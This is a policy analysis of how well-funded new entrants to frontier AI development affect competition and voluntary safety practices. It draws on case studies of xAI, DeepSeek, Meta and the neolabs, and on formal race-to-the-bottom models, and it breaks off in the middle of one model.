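# How well-resourced new entrants to frontier AI affect competition and safety norms

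## What counts as entry, and which safety norms it could change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Few organisations can build them, and the best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Building them takes skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model. These systems might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and their developers might lose control of them. Since 2023 the leading developers have therefore adopted precautions, many of them before any law required them. Governments, large technology firms and investors keep funding new attempts to reach the frontier, and each attempt raises the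 question of how another competitor would affect those precautions.

Because the frontier moves, a frontier model has to be defined relative to other models. *Our mission*, a statement of purpose from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under this definition, a developer a little less than a year behind the leader still counts as a frontier developer.

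Laws usually define frontier models by the compute used to train them, as the think tank Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models*. California's Senate Bill 53, which the legislation tracker AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. A compute threshold can disagree with a measure of capability, especially for newcomers, because distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may bring a developer close to the frontier on far less compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three models above California's threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Those are outside estimates, but a threshold that leaves Google and Anthropic below the frontier is not much use for studying competition, because rivals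 respond to what a system can do.

An entrant is an organisation that starts trying to build frontier systems, or restarts the attempt on a new scale. An incumbent is a developer already at the frontier when the entrant arrives. Entry starts with the attempt, and many entrants may never reach the frontier. (California's statute similarly covers a developer that has only started training a large enough model.) The early starting point matters because incumbents can react to an announcement or a funding round before the entrant has a product.

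### Four kinds of entrant

A state-backed programme is an AI development effort that a government substantially owns, funds or directs. Because it draws on public money, it can run for years without a customer. Governments probably start these programmes for security, prestige and independence from foreign suppliers. Buyers and courts have less influence over a state-backed programme than over a company, and most of the pressure on it comes from other states' actions.

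A large technology firm funds its attempt with income from an existing business, and often enters to protect that business. It has a brand that could be damaged and is already known to regulators. It also has shareholders, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, points to the pressure on public companies to show progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years.

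A heavily funded start-up depends on its investors' expectations. Many such companies are neolabs, which are recently founded, heavily funded AI research companies, usually started by researchers from established laboratories. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. A company with no product can be patient for a while because it has no customers to rush for, but it also has no sales to fall back on when the money runs low. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has $8 billion in reported funding and says that it will keep safety ahead of capability. It is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the company itself, to judge whether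 it would keep that commitment if a rival were about to reach superintelligence first.

A group that leaves an established laboratory brings people who have already built frontier models together, a team that even a well-funded entrant would otherwise need time to assemble. Discovery Loop is a recent case. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues launched it in August 2026, and according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), it had raised $1.2 billion by December, with 43 staff and no product date. Its first aim is to automate machine-learning research, and it may or may not build general-purpose models. A departure like this can shorten an incumbent's lead because the incumbent loses the people the entrant gains. Motives can also be mixed, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the investors and so has a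 stake in a possible competitor.

Many neolabs, including Safe Superintelligence, are both start-ups and breakaway groups. Funding determines how long a lab can keep trying to compete, but know-how matters more for how soon incumbents must take it seriously.

### The safety practices at stake

A safety norm is a practice that people expect developers to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Six safety norms come up often in arguments about entry.

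| Practice | What the developer does | Standing in law |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Publishes a policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards | California, New York and Illinois require one from large developers |
| Pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities | Checks, for example, whether a model could help a novice to make a biological weapon | The EU requires model evaluation; California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but leaves the choice of tests to them |
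| System card | Publishes a document with the model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards | California requires a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one |
| Outside evaluation | Lets an independent body test the model or audit the safeguards | Illinois requires an audit of large developers; California and New York leave it optional |
| Delay of a release | Holds a model back until its safeguards are ready | Largely the developer's own decision |
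| Security of model weights | Protects the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself, from theft | The EU requires cybersecurity measures; California requires large developers to describe theirs |

Some developers release their models' trained parameters, known as open weights, so that others can run and modify the models. For these developers, the last practice matters only until release.

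Safety frameworks began as voluntary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first one to September 2023 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and lists twelve companies with one by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include some safeguards on deployment and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight for halting development.

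Laws now cover part of this. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, sets out in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties, with a voluntary code of practice to fill in the detail. At the US federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, according to CSIS. A draft Senate bill would go further (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), and a leading House bill was still under revision (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

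Even the mandatory part depends on the developers' own choices. California requires a large developer to comply with a framework that the developer writes itself and may change, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a neolab that has billions from investors but no product to sell has only the lighter duties.

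### Why a voluntary practice depends on who else is in the field

Suppose a developer plans to test a model for two months before release, though no law requires it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an analysis written at OpenAI, describes the downsides of such caution for a company. It uses staff and computing resources, it can mean deciding against some products, and, most importantly, it may sacrifice first-mover advantage, the extra gain from arriving or releasing before rivals. A developer can lose that advantage only if it has rivals, and the potential loss grows as they get closer.

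Much of the benefit of a company's safety work goes to other people. Costs and benefits that fall on parties other than the one who acts are called externalities. A disaster, for example, would hurt people who never bought the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research is expensive at the start and its results spill over to others, so companies will tend to do too little of it.

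Few people outside a developer would notice if the two months of testing became two weeks. Anyone can see that a framework or a system card is missing, but hardly any outsiders can tell that the tests behind a system card were hasty, and weak security may stay hidden until somebody steals the weights. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. A developer that breaks a norm unnoticed keeps its reputation, and honest rivals cannot tell whether they are the only ones still following the norm.

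If one developer breaches a safety norm by cutting its testing and moves ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs, and the process can repeat. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or may do so. The developers may end up in much the same order as before, but with worse systems. Some frameworks explicitly allow for this through an adjustment clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals do.

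Askell and colleagues put the decision in a form simple enough to work through. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that its rival keeps up the practice. Let *a* be the developer's payoff if both keep it, *b* if it keeps the practice while the rival drops it, *c* if it drops the practice while the rival keeps it, and *d* if both drop it. Keeping the practice pays when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

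With invented payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, keeping the practice is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the practice will therefore keep it too, for an expected payoff of 8 against 7.2 for dropping it. Suppose an entrant then joins, with a 70 per cent chance of keeping the practice. If one breach is enough to spoil the arrangement, and the two rivals decide independently, the chance that both keep it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. The developer's expected payoff is now 5.6 for keeping the practice and 6.24 for dropping it. Dropping it becomes the better choice because the developer has a second rival to be unsure about, even though the entrant is only slightly less likely than the incumbent to keep the practice.

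The example exaggerates the effect of entry in one respect, because a breach by an entrant two years behind would do little damage. With other payoffs, the number of rivals makes no difference. If a company does better by dropping the practice whatever the others do, it will drop it however much it trusts them. Askell and colleagues also grant that the advantage of moving first may be weak in AI, or that latecomers who learn from the leader's mistakes may do better. Speed would then be worth less, and entry would put less pressure on safety. Companies also care about things other than profit, and their employees certainly do.

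Trust in an entrant also depends on whether it knows the norm and accepts it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), for which the non-profit had reviewers grade developers, gave failing marks to two Chinese companies but cautioned that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, which relies more on regulation. Such a company could be careful in ways an American rival would not recognise. But nationality is a poor guide to the grades. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe.

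### From entry to risk

The argument that an entrant changes safety has several steps. Entry shortens a lead, which is how far one developer is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. A shorter lead changes what developers can gain from speed and from care. These incentives change how developers act, which changes the risk to everyone else.

Each step can fail. An entrant that stays far behind doesn't shorten anyone's lead, at least until incumbents start to believe that it will catch up. If the lead does shrink, there is decent theoretical support for an effect on incentives. Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation is harder when frontrunners are close, because each has more to gain by not cooperating. Even if incentives change, a law or a determined staff may keep safety practices as they were. An entrant can also improve those practices if it competes on safety and incumbents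 have to match it.

Greater restraint at each laboratory may not reduce total risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model of competing laboratories in which the effect of entry on risk depends on how danger scales with the number of laboratories. When every additional laboratory brings a fixed danger of its own, each one may respond to a newcomer by putting a smaller share of its compute into the race, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. An entrant that reaches the frontier also affects risk directly, because it runs frontier systems under its own precautions, good or bad, even if no incumbent changes anything.

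Two other forces produce much the same effects as entry. One is rivalry among incumbents. In Gan's main example, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule on research effort. The 18 months is an assumption borrowed from a forecasting group's scenario, so neither figure is a prediction, but the whole gap between them arises without a new entrant. The other is general technical progress. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories decide, and danger rises with capability. Risk could therefore climb in the year after an entrant appears even if the entrant did nothing to cause it.

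The effect of entry is the difference between what happens with the entrant and what would have happened without it at the same state of technology. We can't observe the second case, and the timing of policy changes isn't enough to infer it. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two revisions in April, another in May, and later a version 3.4. When revisions are this frequent, an entrant's announcement can easily fall within weeks of one by chance. It would be stronger evidence if a developer named the entrant as its reason for a change, or if practice changed only at the developers whose lead the entrant had cut.

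## What it takes for an entrant to reach the frontier

An entrant's effect on incumbents depends largely on how close it gets to the frontier and how soon, since one that stays far behind puts little pressure on them. It needs compute, capital, experienced staff and knowledge of how to train a strong model. It can get that knowledge from published research, open weights and the outputs of rivals' models. A well-funded entrant can buy some of what it needs within weeks, but there are other needs that money hardly helps it meet.

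### What money buys quickly and what it doesn't

Compute is probably the hardest thing for an entrant to match. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, so an entrant that rents enough chips for one big training run has only part of what it needs. With enough money, a company can rent chips straight away or fill its own data centre within months. Chinese entrants have a harder time because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, although smuggling and cloud rental could make up part of the shortfall. Even a well-funded entrant needs time to train a model, and Epoch AI supposes that a training run takes three months, during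 which the leaders move on.

Famous researchers, at least, have lately found it easy to raise capital. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to back Safe Superintelligence. The deal will raise the start-up's compute capacity "by an order of magnitude", according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money*. Much of Nvidia's $5 billion will return to Nvidia as payment for chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence*, so Nvidia is more or less funding its own sales. Covering continuing costs is harder. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, had about 600,000 people a day using its agent Grok Bot by late October. Days later it cut their usage limits, and Musk explained that serving them cost far too much relative to revenue, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly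 limits early* (2026).

An entrant can hire experienced people quickly if it pays enough. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. A rich entrant can outbid even the American companies, but high pay doesn't guarantee that the new hires will work well together or stay when someone else makes a better offer.

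Published research is free to read, and its ideas seem to spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Both examples come from Epoch AI, which is still sceptical that copying closes a tenfold gap. An entrant has to run its own experiments to find out which details matter, and incumbents can also use the published research.

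Open weights save even more time. An entrant can download a strong model, train it further, and have a respectable model of its own in weeks. But it gets only the level of ability that another company chose to release, and companies change their minds about releasing weights. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed ones.

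Distillation is probably the most useful of the shortcuts because it helps a follower much more than a leader. Let *C* be a developer's compute and *e* the useful progress it gets from each unit. The gap that matters is then

(*C*_incumbent / *C*_entrant) × (*e*_incumbent / *e*_entrant).

A new method that both sides adopt raises both values of *e* and leaves the gap unchanged. But if the entrant has a tenth of the incumbent's compute, and distillation makes that compute four times as productive without helping the incumbent, the gap falls from 10 to 2.5. The fourfold gain is only an illustration, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's weak guess, based on patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

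Part of that evidence comes from training smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 scored 97 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 62 per cent on the same tests. One with 1.5 billion scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science, so a narrow skill seems to transfer better than broad knowledge.

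The data needed to distil a model (train another model on its outputs) is cheap to collect. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling from Claude. A distilled model probably still needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and the entrant has to pay for that itself. Incumbents can also keep their best models away from would-be copiers. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 of November 2026 is open only to verified users in specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

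### Three entries that came close

| Entrant | Start | Model at or near the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months |
| Meta (restart) | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |

These times aren't quite comparable, because only xAI started from nothing. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already had engineers and a large stock of AI chips. Meta had been training its Llama models for years.

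Musk's xAI bought compute very quickly. The company says it filled Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months of 2024. Its Grok 4 model later scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's o3, released three months before Grok 4, scored 147.3, and its GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI to train a slightly weaker model, so it had acquired chips faster than it had learned to use them efficiently.

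It has remained a competitor since then but has not taken the lead. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was due for public release in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.6 in August. In November Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which had been released seven weeks earlier. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 in two or three months but, as IBTimes UK notes, gave no independent test results. SpaceX also leases compute to other developers, including Anthropic according to Teslarati, so some of the challenger's capacity now helps an incumbent.

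DeepSeek had much less compute and relied more on efficiency. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a single benchmark, R1 appeared four months after the preview version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the o1 figure is a guess. How close R1 came to the frontier is debatable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider recent open models, such as Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, good enough for many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money. DeepSeek's V4 came out in April 2026, 15 months after R1.

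Meta's restart was the fastest of the three, and it began with the most resources. After its Llama 4 models disappointed, the company set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and offered researchers enormous pay packages. It also paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive became the new lab's head. The day before Meta released its Muse Spark model, Epoch AI was still reserving judgement on what the hiring would achieve. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had first passed about two months before. Heavy spending can therefore bring a company close to the frontier in under a year if it already owns the data centres and has a research organisation to rebuild.

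### Entries that stalled or ended in absorption

Inflection, an American start-up, shows that an entrant needs more than a good model to stay in business. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it with two partners in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in a single round the following year. In March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which paid about $650 million, mainly to license the models. By its own figures, Inflection had got near the frontier in about two years, but it had few paying customers, and a richer rival could hire its staff without buying the company.

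The United Arab Emirates' Falcon models stalled for a different reason. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It was among the strongest open-weight models at the time, performing somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the institute then turned to much smaller models. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates nearly the same amount, 4.2 × 10^24, for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, yet V3.2 scores about 20 points above the original GPT-4 on the Epoch index.

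A couple of years of better methods and data separate the two, and much of that was public by the time DeepSeek needed it. The emirate could presumably have bought a bigger computer in 2023, but not methods that nobody had worked out yet. An institute that kept up its large-scale work could have adopted many of those methods later.

### How close entrants stand now

In the late May 2026 edition of the Epoch index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Muse Spark 155.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, 151.6. The margins of error are wide. Muse Spark's runs from 151.5 to 163.7, so it could be level with GPT-5.5 Pro or with Kimi K2.6. The index also includes Grok 4 (147.4) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5), but their developers have released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to where the companies stand today.

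In its latest overall estimate, from the same month, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to the dated list in *Open-weight models*. A newer figure, from October 2026, is six to seven months, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

A lag in months is an incomplete measure of how far behind an entrant is, because progress comes in jumps. The same 8 points separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score. On another index, Artificial Analysis v4.1, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, which put it only 3.4 months behind because GPT-5.4 had reached that score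 in March. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and an incumbent may care more about that 9-point lead than about the 3.4 months.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points in CAISI's combined rating, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so its odds are more than ten times V4's.

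CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores, and another comparison also found a larger gap on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. An entrant's own launch figures are therefore a poor guide to how worried its rivals should be.

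Official testers agree fairly well about GLM-5.2's cybersecurity capabilities. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found it four to seven months behind the best closed models, and had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity when it was released, but well short of the strongest closed American models.

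### How many neolabs are really competing

*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs that share $23 billion. Singh reports that at most ten of them had anything commercial to offer and that only slightly more than half had published any code.

Investors' counts are higher. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 laboratories that raised $40 billion in three years. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to a Chinese edition of its report, 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes robotics and AI-for-science companies, which probably explains much of the difference. In every count that covers products or revenue, most neolabs have none. Leonis compares the pricing of these companies to an auction of researchers who have left large firms, in which the popularity of one funding round can be used to justify a higher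 price in the next.

*The Economist*'s totals and Leonis's both average about $0.8 billion per laboratory. A single frontier data centre will soon cost tens of billions, so the average neolab can't win on scale, and many don't intend to try. Flapping Airplanes, which raised $1 billion in 2026 without a product on sale, wants to train models with less data and compute. AMI Labs, which the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun promotes, is looking for alternatives to text prediction. Ámbito's *Neolabs* describes both companies. Reflection AI is closer to an ordinary entrant. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that it raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open-source model.

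Many of the founders are betting that current methods are close to a dead end and that a new idea will therefore matter more than a big budget. Mint attributes that belief to a sizeable group of leading researchers, and the top companies dispute it. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about five points between December 2025 and April 2026, which is some evidence against it. Still, an incumbent can't easily rule out that one of several dozen unusual projects will work, and it may get little warning if one does.

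### Rising costs against imitation

The argument that costs will shut newcomers out rests mainly on the tenfold compute gap. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Chinese developers will narrow this much in the next two or three years, given export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips at home. The incumbents could also pull away by using their best models to speed up their own research, even if the compute gap stayed the same. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who has every commercial reason to say otherwise, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may really be widening. On the other hand, people have expected the door to close before. Radical Ventures recalls that the frontier looked largely settled after ChatGPT, because start-ups seemed unable to raise enough money, and then they raised it. (Radical invests in start-ups and would like this to continue, and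 raising money is not the same as reaching the frontier.)

Entrants can catch up by imitation because the compute needed to reach any given level of ability soon falls. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth of that and scores 16 points higher on the Epoch index. Such savings have let followers stay within months of the leaders on a fraction of their compute. But shortcuts that work mainly for followers, such as copying and distillation, depend on the leaders' work. They bring an entrant towards the level the leaders recently held, which the leaders have usually passed by then. To overtake them, an entrant needs better ideas than theirs or comparable resources, and most of the big ideas so far, including reasoning models, have come from the companies with the most compute.

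This evidence suggests that reaching the frontier is getting harder for some kinds of entrant but not for others. A competent team with a few billion dollars can probably stay four to eight months behind the leaders, as long as the leaders keep selling access to strong models and somebody keeps releasing weights. Getting closer has taken resources on the scale of Meta's or Musk's, and neither of them has held the lead. Incumbents can therefore expect imitators within a year of almost any release, but a challenge for first place only from a handful of very rich organisations, unless one of the neolabs is right that current methods are a dead end.

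## Why one more competitor can raise the risk: the formal models

An entrant that comes within a few months of the leaders gives them a reason to hurry. The added danger depends on what a developer gains by finishing first and on how much its own haste changes the chance of a disaster. Researchers have modeled these quantities mathematically since at least 2013. The models leave out most differences between companies, but they show which assumptions the worry about an extra competitor depends on. Some also include cases in which the extra competitor does no harm.

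### Why a team that might lose cuts its safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because no other team finishes its AI.

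A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut gains the team ε·*se*/µ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the cut costs ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at

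*s* = µ/(*en*),

or they stay at full safety if µ/(*en*) is 1 or more. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*.

In this case an extra team raises the risk because it leaves each team with less to lose by being careless. A team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose than a team with an even chance, because its carelessness will probably never matter. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

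Real teams know more than this. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ, and would want to if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to try.

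At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give the following chances of a disaster.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

When µ is 1, a third team raises the risk whatever the teams know. When µ is 4, meaning that skill matters much more than recklessness, a third team raises the risk only if capabilities are public. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk stays at zero until there are more than eight teams. (Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but their own formula gives zero risk whenever *n* is no larger than µ/*e*.) If teams know only their own capability, a third team lowers the risk once µ is above about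 2.7, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" placed the field close to the no-information case, because nobody could tell how hard AI was or which route would work. Developers now publish test scores, and government institutes estimate how many months one model trails another, so the public-capability case is probably now the closest of the three. In that case, an extra team always raises the average risk, because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

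But not every entrant shrinks the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, which means a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If an entrant then arrives 0.1 behind the leader, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. An entrant that comes third changes neither figure, and one far ahead of everybody could restore a comfortable lead. By this reasoning, a developer four to eight months behind the leader adds pressure only if the present runner-up is further back than that.

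### Racing for a prize that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, the industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, more goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

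There is also a critical number of firms beyond which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, yet the firms still race. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that the winner gains 100 if all goes well and that a catastrophe costs every firm 400, including any that stayed out. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, the expected value of winning is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, or 25. At 30 per cent it is 70 − 120, or −50, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race, or stays out while others run, can expect −120, which is 70 worse than winning. The expected value of winning turns negative when the risk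 passes 20 per cent, but an entrant that pushed the risk above that level would not make any firm stop.

The loss of 120 is the same for the winner and the losers, so it cancels out. Even with a catastrophe ten times as bad (4,000 instead of 400), the advantage of winning would still be 70. The same happens in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when to deploy AGI, where the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing. In the invented example, the loss cancels out only because the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. If a firm's own haste raises that chance, the firm has at least some reason to slow down.

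In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have room for safety work alongside capability work, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A large investment in an existing laboratory could therefore help in a field of two or three and do harm in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and they find that cautious public entry can help in some environments.

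Their result may also explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A firm above the critical number would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, even though it loses by slowing down alone. (It might also want rules that keep newcomers out, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.)

### How much one more laboratory speeds up the others

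Gan numerically models a similar problem, in which laboratories race to surpass human scientists. Each laboratory keeps 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capability research brings an earlier finish but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most capable systems arrive.

The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the total accumulated hazard. Let *V*, the value of a month, be the amount by which *H* would fall if every laboratory took a month longer. Let *N* be the number of laboratories and *r* the monthly discount rate, which is what a laboratory loses by getting paid a month later. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's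 odds against a rival by exp(κ).

Now suppose that one laboratory considers taking a month longer on its own.

1. It carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*.
2. It loses *r* because its payoff comes later.
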